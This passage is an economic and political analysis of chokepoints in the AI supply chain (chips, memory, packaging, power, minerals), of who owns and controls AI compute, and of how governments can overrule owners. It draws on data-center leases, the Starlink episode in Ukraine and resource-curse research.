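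Those chips give buyers an alternative to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts shipments of Google's TPU chips at the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. But TSMC makes the chips for Google, Amazon, AMD and Nvidia, so a buyer who switches between them still needs TSMC. The main exception is Huawei, which had about 6% of AI chips in 2025 and relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

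### Memory, packaging and fabs

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most expensive component of an AI accelerator, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. TSMC's main packaging method for AI accelerators is called CoWoS.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its most advanced processor production. The rest of that production went into phones, computers and other products. If a fire destroyed a fifth of the world's advanced processor capacity, AI companies could outbid phone makers for what was left. They couldn't do the same for packaging or memory, because they already buy almost all of it.

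The index doesn't capture this difference. HBM has three suppliers and scores much lower than packaging, but in December 2025 a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the worst in his 25 years in the industry. If one of the three stopped selling, the other two would have little to spare. By Micron's estimate, the market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, so a customer that lost its supplier would also be competing for supply with other customers that were expanding.

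TSMC has shown that packaging capacity can grow quickly. It doesn't publish its capacity, but trade-press estimates put it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. This roughly fivefold increase suggests that buildings and machines are not the main obstacle for a company that already knows how to do the work. A newcomer would have to learn it first, and nobody can be sure how long that would take.

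Taiwan has 92% of leading-edge chip production, according to Akimitsu, and TSMC has about 90%, according to Epoch AI. Taiwan and TSMC are different chokepoints, even though their shares are similar today. TSMC is building fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany, which will make its customers less dependent on Taiwan but just as dependent on TSMC.

TSMC in turn needs EUV machines, which score 10,000 on Akimitsu's measure because ASML is the only maker. One of these machines weighs 165 tons and etches features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Others are trying to copy them, but for now a company needs ASML's cooperation to build a new leading-edge fab. A company that already has the machines and can keep them in repair needs ASML much less. Other parts of the chain are less concentrated. Five firms supply 70% of chipmaking equipment, five supply 90% of silicon wafers, and three supply 74% of chip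 design software.

### Electricity

Unlike chips, electricity is something many companies can produce. US power plants generated 4,430 terawatt-hours in 2025, and a very large data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, or 0.2% of that total. A national electricity shortage is therefore unlikely to stop that data center, but a local problem easily could. The power plant's owner, the power lines' owner and whoever approves connections to the lines may each be able to cause one.

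Power plants are in principle the easiest of the three to replace, since another plant can usually sell to the same grid. If no existing plant has power to spare, someone has to build a new one. A typical new US generator now waits about five years for permission to connect, up from under two years in 2008, and about 2,600 gigawatts of proposed capacity is waiting to connect, according to a 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report cited by Akimitsu. These figures cover only power plants, since data centers that want to draw power go through a separate process. Behind-the-meter generators that never send power to the public grid may be able to avoid the wait.

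Transmission is harder to replace. A new line can take four to eight years, and a data center can rarely choose between lines. Marciniak notes that companies can sometimes plan a large power plant faster than the high-voltage line that would carry its output, because the line needs permits and land along its whole route. The owner of the existing line therefore has leverage over both the plant and its customer.

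A connection right is permission to draw a certain amount of power from the grid at a certain place. Grid companies and regulators grant these rights and can attach conditions. In Ireland, data centers' share of electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, and the regulator now requires new data centers to provide generation or storage that matches the maximum power they request. A company that wants to build has to accept such terms or go elsewhere. A company that is already connected is less exposed to new terms, and its competitors may have to wait years for a connection. The owner of an old, inefficient data center with a large connection may therefore have more leverage than the owner of a better building without one.

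### Gallium and rare earths

Gallium has one of the highest scores on Akimitsu's scale, but his account of its production suggests that others could replace Chinese supply in a few years. Gallium is a by-product of aluminum refining, so refiners would need to add recovery equipment to existing plants, but nobody would have to open a new mine. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product, and recover almost none of the gallium in it. A study he cites estimates that existing aluminum and zinc operations could yield five times the current world production of gallium.

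Countries outside China have little financial reason to produce gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese material appeared, and a new producer would face the same risk. Akimitsu therefore suggests that governments guarantee a buyer or a minimum price. World production in 2025 was only about 909 tonnes, so a stockpile would also be practical.

Rare earths have a lower score than gallium and are harder to do without. Manufacturers use them in strong magnets for motors and wind turbines, and an economy full of robots would need a lot of motors. Magnets made without rare earths are about a tenth as strong. Recyclers collect less than 5% of old magnets. A new mine takes a decade or more from discovery to first production, or four to five years to build at a known deposit, and the ore then needs a processing plant. China has about half of the world's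 reserves but does 90% of the processing, so other countries are shorter of processing plants than of ore.

Buyers can still stretch their supplies of rare earths. Manufacturers already use nearly 30% less per unit than in 2010. The US Department of Energy estimates that if the price doubled, certain magnets would contain about 43% less of the scarcer "heavy" rare earths. Such savings would help a robot maker get through a partial shortage, but not a complete cutoff.

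Battery makers have found ways to do without cobalt. China refines 79% of it, but cobalt-free batteries grew from about 10% of the electric-vehicle market in 2020 to more than 55% in 2025. A refiner that threatened to withhold cobalt from a battery maker today would therefore have much less leverage than its market share suggests.

### What the scores can't tell

Cobalt, gallium and rare earths illustrate an old objection to measuring power by market share. Akimitsu acknowledges that a supplier with a high share may not be able to raise prices if other firms can easily enter the market or if the buyer is also powerful. The index measures who supplies an input now but not how long a replacement would take, and the replacement time matters more for an owner's veto.

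The scores also mix companies with countries. ASML can refuse an order on its own, although governments can also tell it to refuse one. China's 99% share of gallium is split among producers who would normally compete for customers, so the score reflects a real threat only if Beijing makes them act together, as it did with its export restrictions. Counting by country instead of by company can also change the score greatly. Akimitsu's score for the development of leading AI models is around 490 by company and around 5,500 by country, because almost all of the companies are American or Chinese.

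Some entries rest on weaker evidence than others. Akimitsu's gallium figure comes from official US Geological Survey statistics, but the packaging and memory shares come from market researchers, and the model score comes from a single platform whose customers may not be typical. These weaknesses hardly affect the top of the ranking, where one supplier clearly dominates. They matter more for cloud and accelerators, where a different measure could move a market across the 1,800 threshold.

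### Stopping and slowing

A supplier's refusal takes effect faster when the buyer uses up the input than when the buyer keeps it. A data center uses electricity the moment it arrives, so after a power cut it has only its backup supply. An Irish data center with enough generators for its whole load could keep running as long as someone delivered fuel, but the fuel supplier could then shut it down by refusing to deliver.

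If a chip company refused to sell, the effect would be slow because buyers would keep the accelerators they have, and the delay would be longer for companies further up the chain. According to Epoch AI, fabs make the processor about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before. If TSMC's packaging plants closed tomorrow, new accelerators would therefore keep shipping for around two months, or almost four if only the fabs closed. If ASML refused to sell new machines, it would not affect chip production until those machines would have started work. A ban on gallium exports would have to last longer than manufacturers' stocks.

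A slowdown can still be a serious threat. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A company that planned to grow at that rate but received no new chips would have less than a third of the computing power it expected after one year, and about a tenth after two. It might concede a great deal to get its deliveries back if its competitors were still receiving chips. But if everyone lost their deliveries at once, no company would fall behind the others, and the economy would carry on with the machines it had.

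### How long could an AI economy run without new chips?

This depends on how long chips last, which is disputed because a lot of money is at stake. Hyperscalers spread the cost of their chips over four to six years in their accounts. If the chips last only two or three years, profits are lower than reported. Fortune (2025) reported that Michael Burry, an investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, expects big technology companies to understate their chip costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia, which has an interest in the answer because it sells the chips, defends the four-to-six-year estimate.

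The evidence that AI chips last for many years is better than the evidence that they wear out quickly. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces a popular claim that chips last "three years at most" to an anonymous source whom a research firm probably paid for an interview. He contrasts this claim with records from Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, over 95% of the processors still worked after three years. After six years, 60% to over 90% still worked, depending on their position. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chips, which were introduced in 2020. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, in full use.

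Newer chips run hotter, so they may fail sooner than Titan's did. SpaceDaily cites a Meta study that found a 9% annual failure rate among the chips used for its Llama model. Technicians can repair some failures, so the share of chips lost for good is probably lower. *Measured from the feed* (2026), which estimates the environmental impact of AI video, accounts for the uncertainty by assuming that a chip is equally likely to last any length of time from three to seven years.

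Operators retire many chips before they break. By Epoch AI's count, developers stop using a chip to train the largest models about 3.9 years after its release, although it remains useful for other work. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a newer chip can earn several times as much per kilowatt where electricity is scarce, so an operator may throw out old chips that still work. Nobody would do this if no new chips were coming, so for an economy cut off from the fabs, the relevant figure is how long chips physically last.

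Most chips are very young when deliveries stop. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, so two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If sales have grown at this rate for a long time, the share of all computing power ever sold that is less than x years old is 1 − 2.5^(−x), or 60% for one year and 84% for two.

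Suppose that every chip works for exactly L years, and that deliveries stop. After t years, only the chips that were younger than L − t at the cutoff still work. The fraction of the original computing power that remains is

(1 − 2.5^(−(L − t))) / (1 − 2.5^(−L))

If chips last six years, the fraction left after three years is (1 − 2.5^(−3)) / (1 − 2.5^(−6)), or 94%. The last column of the table uses a steady loss of 9% of the remaining chips each year instead of a fixed life.

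| Years without new chips | Left if chips last 3 years | Left if chips last 6 years | Left if 9% fail each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 91% |
| 2 | 64% | 98% | 83% |
| 3 | 0% | 94% | 75% |
| 5 | 0% | 60% | 62% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 57% |

Real chips don't all fail at the same age, so the sudden drops to zero are artificial. The economy keeps nearly two thirds of its computing power for two years under the most pessimistic assumption, and more than half for five years under the other two. Its operators could also shut down the least valuable uses first. If a third of the computing power went to entertainment, the economy could lose that third without closing any factories.

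The estimate leaves out everything else in the building that can fail, including networking equipment, ordinary processors, power supplies and cooling pumps, many of which contain chips. Operators can strip dead servers for parts, but a shortage of one cheap component that nobody stocked could still idle expensive machines, as a shortage of Nexperia's chips did at Honda. Closing every fab in the world would therefore do more damage than the table suggests, and losing only TSMC's most advanced fabs would do less.

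The chips in use are also young because sales have grown rapidly. If sales had been constant for years, the chips would be spread evenly across all ages. Without new deliveries, half of the computing power would be gone after three years if chips last six years, and after 18 months if they last three. As an AI economy stops expanding, fab owners would have less power over its growth, but they could shut it down sooner by stopping deliveries.

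## Are the owners firms, states or individuals, and whom do they answer to?

American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and governments own or regulate much of the electricity supply. In a few of the largest companies, one or two founders hold so many votes that other shareholders cannot outvote them. These differences affect who can order a refusal to supply power, computing or chips, and who benefits if the threat of refusal works.

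### Owners and users of AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad.

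These figures describe control more than legal ownership. Epoch AI warns that outside investors may own part of what it attributes to a technology company, and that lenders may have a claim on the rest. For example, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the joint venture for Hyperion, a data center in Louisiana, but Meta manages the construction and will rent the finished buildings.

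The best-known AI developers own few of the chips they use. The table gives estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Computing power used (million H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
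| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that very roughly 16 million were in operation worldwide, so the five developers' share was under 40%. The rest probably went to smaller developers' language models, models that anyone can download, and AI for other purposes, such as choosing advertisements and posts on social media. A data center owner that lost OpenAI or Anthropic as a customer could therefore look for other customers in a large market.

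That may change within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps a fifth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their use every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. A large landlord could then find no other tenant to replace them, and the two companies could not find enough spare capacity to replace the landlord.

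### Does the landlord or the tenant have the stronger hand?

The contracts between SpaceX and Anthropic are a good test because both companies filed to go public in 2026 and their filings disclosed some of the terms. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power at its Colossus data centers. The agreement ran to May 2029, but either side could end it with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

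Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the company could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. This condition did not appear in the formal press release (Fortune, 2026). The programmer and blogger Simon Willison presumed that Musk would decide for himself what counted as harm, and called the condition a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. Musk later added a more ordinary reason for taking the computers back, writing that SpaceX had asked for the short lease and might need the capacity itself if computing power became very scarce (The Next Web, *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*).

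The shortage of chips favored SpaceX. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily find other customers for the capacity. Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% during the year, and suggested that Anthropic might be paying well above the market rate. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, or about two and a half to four months of the original rent. Ninety days is far too short to build a replacement, so Anthropic would have to find existing computers.

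By October, SpaceX had more to lose. Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion and would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity. Neither side could give notice on one agreement before January 2027, or on the other before March 2027. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that the two big tenants now brought in more than half of SpaceX's income.

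After reports that Anthropic might stop renting SpaceX's computers in mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to have them back but that the opposite might happen, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). He would have had a reason to say this whether or not it was true. But SpaceX can train its own Grok models on the machines if Anthropic leaves, a fallback that the owner of a power plant built for one customer lacks.

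Renting data centers from several companies protects Anthropic. The first one it rented from SpaceX held about 300,000 H100 equivalents, which was a fifth of the combined total of that data center and the capacity Anthropic used in December 2025. Losing it would have hurt Anthropic but not shut it down. Amazon and Google, which have rented to Anthropic for longer, own shares in it and would lose part of their investment if they cut it off. But they also sell competing AI models, which gives them a reason to do so.

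Anthropic's long-term commitments may be its greatest weakness as a tenant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its total commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic would still owe rent on computers it didn't need. SpaceX would benefit from any contract it could enforce, but threatening to evict a tenant would give it very little leverage when many data centers were empty.

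In late 2026, data center landlords can charge high prices and can probably win other concessions from AI developers who need capacity quickly. No single landlord can block OpenAI or Anthropic, but Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle could if they all refused to supply them.

### Managers and shareholders

In most large companies, the person who decides to refuse to supply a customer owns very little of the business. *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, described this pattern in 1932 after examining who could choose the board of directors at the 200 largest American companies outside finance. In 44% of them, with 58% of the group's wealth, shares were so widely scattered that the managers effectively chose the board themselves. Shareholders still had a right to the profits, but they no longer controlled the companies.

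ASML and TSMC are modern companies of this kind. ASML's biggest shareholders are investment managers, each with around a tenth of the shares or less. A Dutch foundation has an option on preference shares, which it can use to stop a hostile takeover. Taiwan's government provided nearly half of TSMC's capital when the company began in 1987, but the government's development fund now holds only about 6%. Foreign investors own most of the rest.

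The managers of such a company can refuse an order when they expect to profit from refusing. They would find it harder to give up a large part of its sales for a political aim, because shareholders could sell their shares, sue or vote for new directors. A shareholder who wanted ASML to stop selling to a dangerous customer would need many others to agree. These constraints make widely held firms fairly predictable suppliers, but not answerable to the public. The richest tenth of American households own close to 90% of the shares that households hold, according to the Federal Reserve.

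### Founders who cannot be outvoted

Berle and Means also found that in 21% of their companies someone kept control through a legal device without owning most of the shares. One such device is a class of shares with extra votes. Suppose a founder holds a fraction b of a company's shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote. The founder's portion of the votes is

10b / (1 + 9b)

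A founder has more than half the votes when b, their fraction of the shares, is greater than 1/11. They can therefore win every ordinary vote with a little over 9% of the shares, while other shareholders bear about 91% of any loss.

Meta's ten-vote shares make up 13.5% of all its shares but carry 61% of the votes, based on the share counts in its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, owns nearly all of the ten-vote shares. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a third class of shares with no votes, so its founders can keep control with an even smaller stake. Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), though together they own only about 6% of the shares. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed about whether to cut off a customer and put it to a vote, the other shareholders would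 decide.

Musk had 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX before it sold shares to the public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). A group of pension fund overseers calculated that he would have 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity after the sale. Only holders of the shares that carry ten votes each can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and Musk controls those shares. The overseers complained in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that he therefore can't be removed without his own consent. The same shares also elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

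At the end of 2025, these arrangements gave four people voting control over companies with almost two fifths of all the AI computing power ever sold. Google had about 25%, Meta about 11% and Musk's xAI, which SpaceX later bought, about 3%. Larry Ellison has nearly as much control over Oracle, which has a single class of stock, because he owns about 40% of the shares. Microsoft and Amazon have no shareholder with comparable power.

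Special voting shares make an owner's threats more credible. Customers know that a manager who gave up $3 billion a month to make a political point would soon face angry shareholders. A founder with 79% of the votes doesn't need the other shareholders' permission, so he can keep going for as long as the company's money and his own patience last. He still needs employees who will carry out the order, and he still has legal duties to the other shareholders.

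### States, funds and utilities

Governments own much more of the electricity system than of the chip industry. State Grid, a Chinese government company, supplies over a billion people. France has owned all of EDF, which runs the country's nuclear plants, since 2023. Even Musk's Colossus data centers in Memphis buy grid power from the city-owned utility, which buys it from the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority. The president nominates the Authority's directors and the Senate confirms them. No shareholder can dismiss Musk, but he depends partly on these two public bodies for electricity, although SpaceX also has gas turbines on site.

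Elsewhere in the United States, most people buy electricity from investor-owned utilities. Each utility has a local monopoly, and in return a state commission approves its prices. It usually also has a duty to serve, which means it cannot turn away a customer who accepts the approved terms. So even if a data center depends on a utility for power, the utility may have no right to use that dependence to demand a higher price or refuse service.

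A regulated utility can ask its state commission for better terms. In 2025 Ohio's commission approved a rule requiring AEP Ohio's large new data center customers to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. Other customers also had an interest in the rule, because they might otherwise have paid for power lines that the data centers never used. The utility's leverage from owning the wires protected some of the public in this case because a public body decided how the utility could use it.

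Governments have also bought shares in chipmakers. In August 2025 the United States agreed to take 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also received warrants to buy a further 5% at a fixed price, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its own factories falls below 51%. The purchase made a sale of the factories less attractive, but the government would need other powers to tell Intel whom to supply.

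Sovereign funds, which invest a state's money, hold growing stakes in data centers. MGX, a fund from Abu Dhabi, helped finance OpenAI's Stargate project and joined a group that agreed in 2025 to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support, and these made up about 15% of its AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI finds that companies seem to own most of these projects, so states hold fewer chips than the label suggests.

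A small stake in a company gives even a very rich fund little power over it. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion, but more than 75% of the votes approved it.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Musk had already used his control over infrastructure to block a wartime attack. In 2022 the Ukrainian army relied heavily on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to communicate at the front. That September, Ukraine tried to attack Russian warships at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea with sea drones guided through Starlink, but the drones lost their connection near the coast and the attack failed.

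Elon Musk wrote that he had refused Ukraine's emergency request to extend Starlink coverage to Sevastopol, in Crimea, because SpaceX would have been complicit in "a major act of war." The first published account, in Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), had wrongly said that Musk secretly told engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea. Isaacson accepted Musk's correction that there had been no coverage to switch off. Musk later gave American sanctions on Crimea as another reason for refusing, and said he would have obeyed an order from the president to provide the service.

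Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut existing Starlink coverage in parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. It cited three people familiar with the order. According to the report, at least a hundred terminals lost service, and a Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav stalled as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, Musk withdrew a service that soldiers were using in battle, which is much more serious than declining to extend one.

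Even by his own account, Musk personally blocked a Ukrainian military operation during the war, which makes this one of the clearest cases of an individual veto. No board had to vote, the engineers cooperated, and Ukraine had no equivalent to Starlink to turn to.

Musk's veto over Ukraine's use of Starlink delayed particular operations by weeks but did not decide the campaign. Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with sea drones again on October 29, 2022, and by mid-November it had retaken Beryslav and the city of Kherson. Musk's power over the service also became less personal when SpaceX signed a contract with the Pentagon for Starlink in Ukraine, which the Pentagon confirmed in June 2023.

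People dispute whether the refusal protected anyone. Musk feared that an attack on the fleet could lead to nuclear war. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, replied that the ships Musk had spared later fired missiles at Ukrainian cities. Musk might have been right about the danger, but the people a mistake would have harmed could not question him beforehand or remove him afterwards.

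### Would anyone else benefit from the owners' veto?

An AI-run economy could make governments less dependent on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on resource revenue rather than taxes. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, extends the comparison to military power. Binder writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate." Automated factories would produce both revenue and weapons with few people, so rulers would need neither taxpayers nor soldiers.

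Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse" in a 2025 essay series of that name. They compare it to the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to be poor, corrupt or badly governed. If powerful people earn their money from AI rather than from other people's work, they have less reason to pay for schools, hospitals or anything else that makes workers productive. The argument applies to companies as well as governments.

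The tax side of this can be put in numbers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reproduce a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labor, as a share of GDP. If α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly the taxable labor base shrinks when taxes rise, the maximum is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

For example, if ε = 0.5, the limit falls from 50% of GDP when capital receives a third of income to below 5% when capital receives 95%. The lower limit would not pay for a modern state. The government would have to tax something else, and in an AI-run economy the obvious candidates are the companies that own the machines.

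The owners of data centers and power plants would then have leverage over the government, because it would depend on them for revenue as it now depends on millions of workers. A few companies can also coordinate much more easily than millions of workers. Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax," a surcharge on the units of text that AI models process. The companies that run the computers would count the tokens and report the tax due, which could work well while the government is strong enough to audit them. Irwin and colleagues want the tax passed early, before governments lose the incentive to pass it.

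### Evidence from oil states

Michael Ross tested the political half of the resource curse in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He found that countries with larger oil exports relative to GDP tended to be less democratic five years later, including outside the Middle East. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. He used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and scored each government's democracy from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) and the country's earlier score.

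Ross found some support for three explanations of why oil wealth hinders democracy. Oil governments can keep taxes low and buy loyalty with public money. They can also spend more on the police and army. Finally, an economy built on oil may not bring the education and specialized work that help people organize. The first two explanations would apply to a government funded by data centers at least as well as to one funded by oil.

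Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected to comparing countries with one another because bad government may cause dependence on oil, as when a weak or despotic state fails to develop other industries. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on resources. They also compared resource-rich countries with resource-poor neighbors. They found no general move toward dictatorship, and in many of their tests the countries became slightly more democratic.

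The disagreement was partly about dates. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until governments nationalized the industry in the 1970s. They reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data, allowing for a break around that time, and found that oil did hinder democracy in the later period. This suggests that the political effects depend on who collects the money, not just on how much there is. If private companies kept most of the profits from data centers, a government might be as poor as the oil states were before 1970, while the companies became very powerful.

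In a later study, *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found that when a dictatorship's oil income rises, rival groups become less likely to overthrow it and set up their own dictatorship. When they compared each country with itself over time, they did not find that oil made a change to democracy less likely. Together, the studies give good evidence that oil money helps existing autocrats stay in power, but much weaker evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies.

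Rulers do not always neglect people they can do without. Kuwait gives its citizens public jobs, housing support and free health care. But citizens are only about a third of the population. Foreign workers make up most of the rest and get far less, although the economy could not run without them. Being needed has not won them a share of the oil money. Citizenship has mattered more, and the state decides who has it.

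Norway is the usual counterexample. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, owns 67% of Equinor, the largest producer, and saves most of the revenue in a fund now worth around $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 per inhabitant. The finance ministry sets the fund's rules and parliament oversees it. Under a guideline introduced in 2001, governments should on average spend only the fund's expected real return, which the government now estimates at 3% a year.

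Norway benefited from building its institutions before companies found its first big oil field in 1969. Men had the vote by 1898 and women by 1913, and by 1969 the country also had an honest civil service, strong unions and voters who could punish a government that wasted the oil money. A country that waited until AI produced most of its income would have to build such institutions after its people had lost much of their leverage.

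Norway has also kept taxing its citizens through half a century of oil income. The fund covers about a quarter of the government's budget, and most of the rest comes from taxes on ordinary work, spending and business, so the government still depends on Norwegians working.

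## Can governments overrule the owners?

A government can order the owner of a power plant, data center or chip factory to stop, to keep running, to supply a particular customer or not to sell to a particular country. In an emergency it can sometimes take over the facility. Even a founder whom shareholders can't outvote is subject to these powers. But governments can stop a planned facility much more easily than a running one, and some of the facilities they most want to control are abroad.

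### Refusing a connection or a permit

A developer needs several permissions to open a data center, usually including a grid connection, local approval for the building and an air permit for any large generators. An official who withholds one of them can hold up the whole project without seizing anything.

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first US state to pause new large data centers statewide, when Governor Kathy Hochul halted those above 50 megawatts for up to a year. The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium, but Hochul acted by executive order instead, according to *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026). A governor can generally withdraw such an order without the legislature's approval. The pause was still in force in early December, when a bill with stringent rules for data centers was on its way to Hochul, according to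 *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

Texas matters more to the industry, because a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the US is due to be built there. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott, who had courted data centers for years, told the state's utility regulator and its grid operator, ERCOT, to approve no more of them until they had audited the pending projects. Companies had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand, about 90% of it for data centers (Foley, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification*, 2026). ERCOT limited the audit to the 250 to 300 projects in its first batch. Even these would need 200 gigawatts, more than twice the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met (Cobler, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, 2026).

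In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to issue no permits to data center projects. The agency's automated filing system kept approving some construction permits until two advocacy groups noticed in October (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). The agency then suspended 17 approvals and went back to paper applications that its staff could review. In an economy where software makes most such decisions, a governor would also need to make sure that the software was updated to follow the order.

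Abbott lost the election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to stop all new approvals until the legislature passed new laws. By November 16 the environmental agency was issuing permits again. One of the first went to a gas plant of about 750 megawatts for a data center that SpaceX plans at Starbase. The grid audit was unfinished in early December, with results due on December 10. Hinojosa takes office on January 19 and can replace Abbott's directives at once, but a law passed next spring would not normally take effect until September 2027. Developers therefore have about nine weeks between the restart of permitting and her inauguration to collect environmental permits that she may find hard to revoke.

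Voters in other states also turned against data centers. Ten states had 41 local ballot measures on the subject, and voters favored restrictions or opposed development in 40 of them. Georgia elected a governor who had campaigned for a statewide pause. The energy analytics firm Orennia estimates that the elections put 191 gigawatts of planned capacity at new risk, mainly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*).

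New Mexico used its position as a landowner to block a gas pipeline to a data center. Oracle and OpenAI are building the data center, Project Jupiter, as part of OpenAI's Stargate program, and plan to run it on a 2.45-gigawatt gas plant at the site. The pipeline company Energy Transfer wanted to bring the gas across state trust land. Land commissioner Stephanie Garcia Richard refused in March 2026 and again in July, citing environmental concerns and the small revenue the state would get, according to D'Ammassa (2026), in *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*. Energy Transfer now expects the pipeline in 2027, and in November the finished buildings still had no power. The pipeline was originally a $60 million project, while the county had authorized up to $165 billion in bonds for the data center.

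The companies still have ways around Garcia Richard's refusal. Oracle has considered bringing in gas by truck (Gentin 2026, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*). Energy Transfer has also applied to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. In *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a company with a federal certificate for a gas pipeline can take the land it needs through the courts, even from a state. New Mexico's attorney general is contesting the commission's environmental review, which left out the data center's emissions (Bowling 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review of proposed Project Jupiter gas*). Garcia Richard's second term runs out at the end of the year, and her successor could also reverse the decision.

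### Switching off a data center

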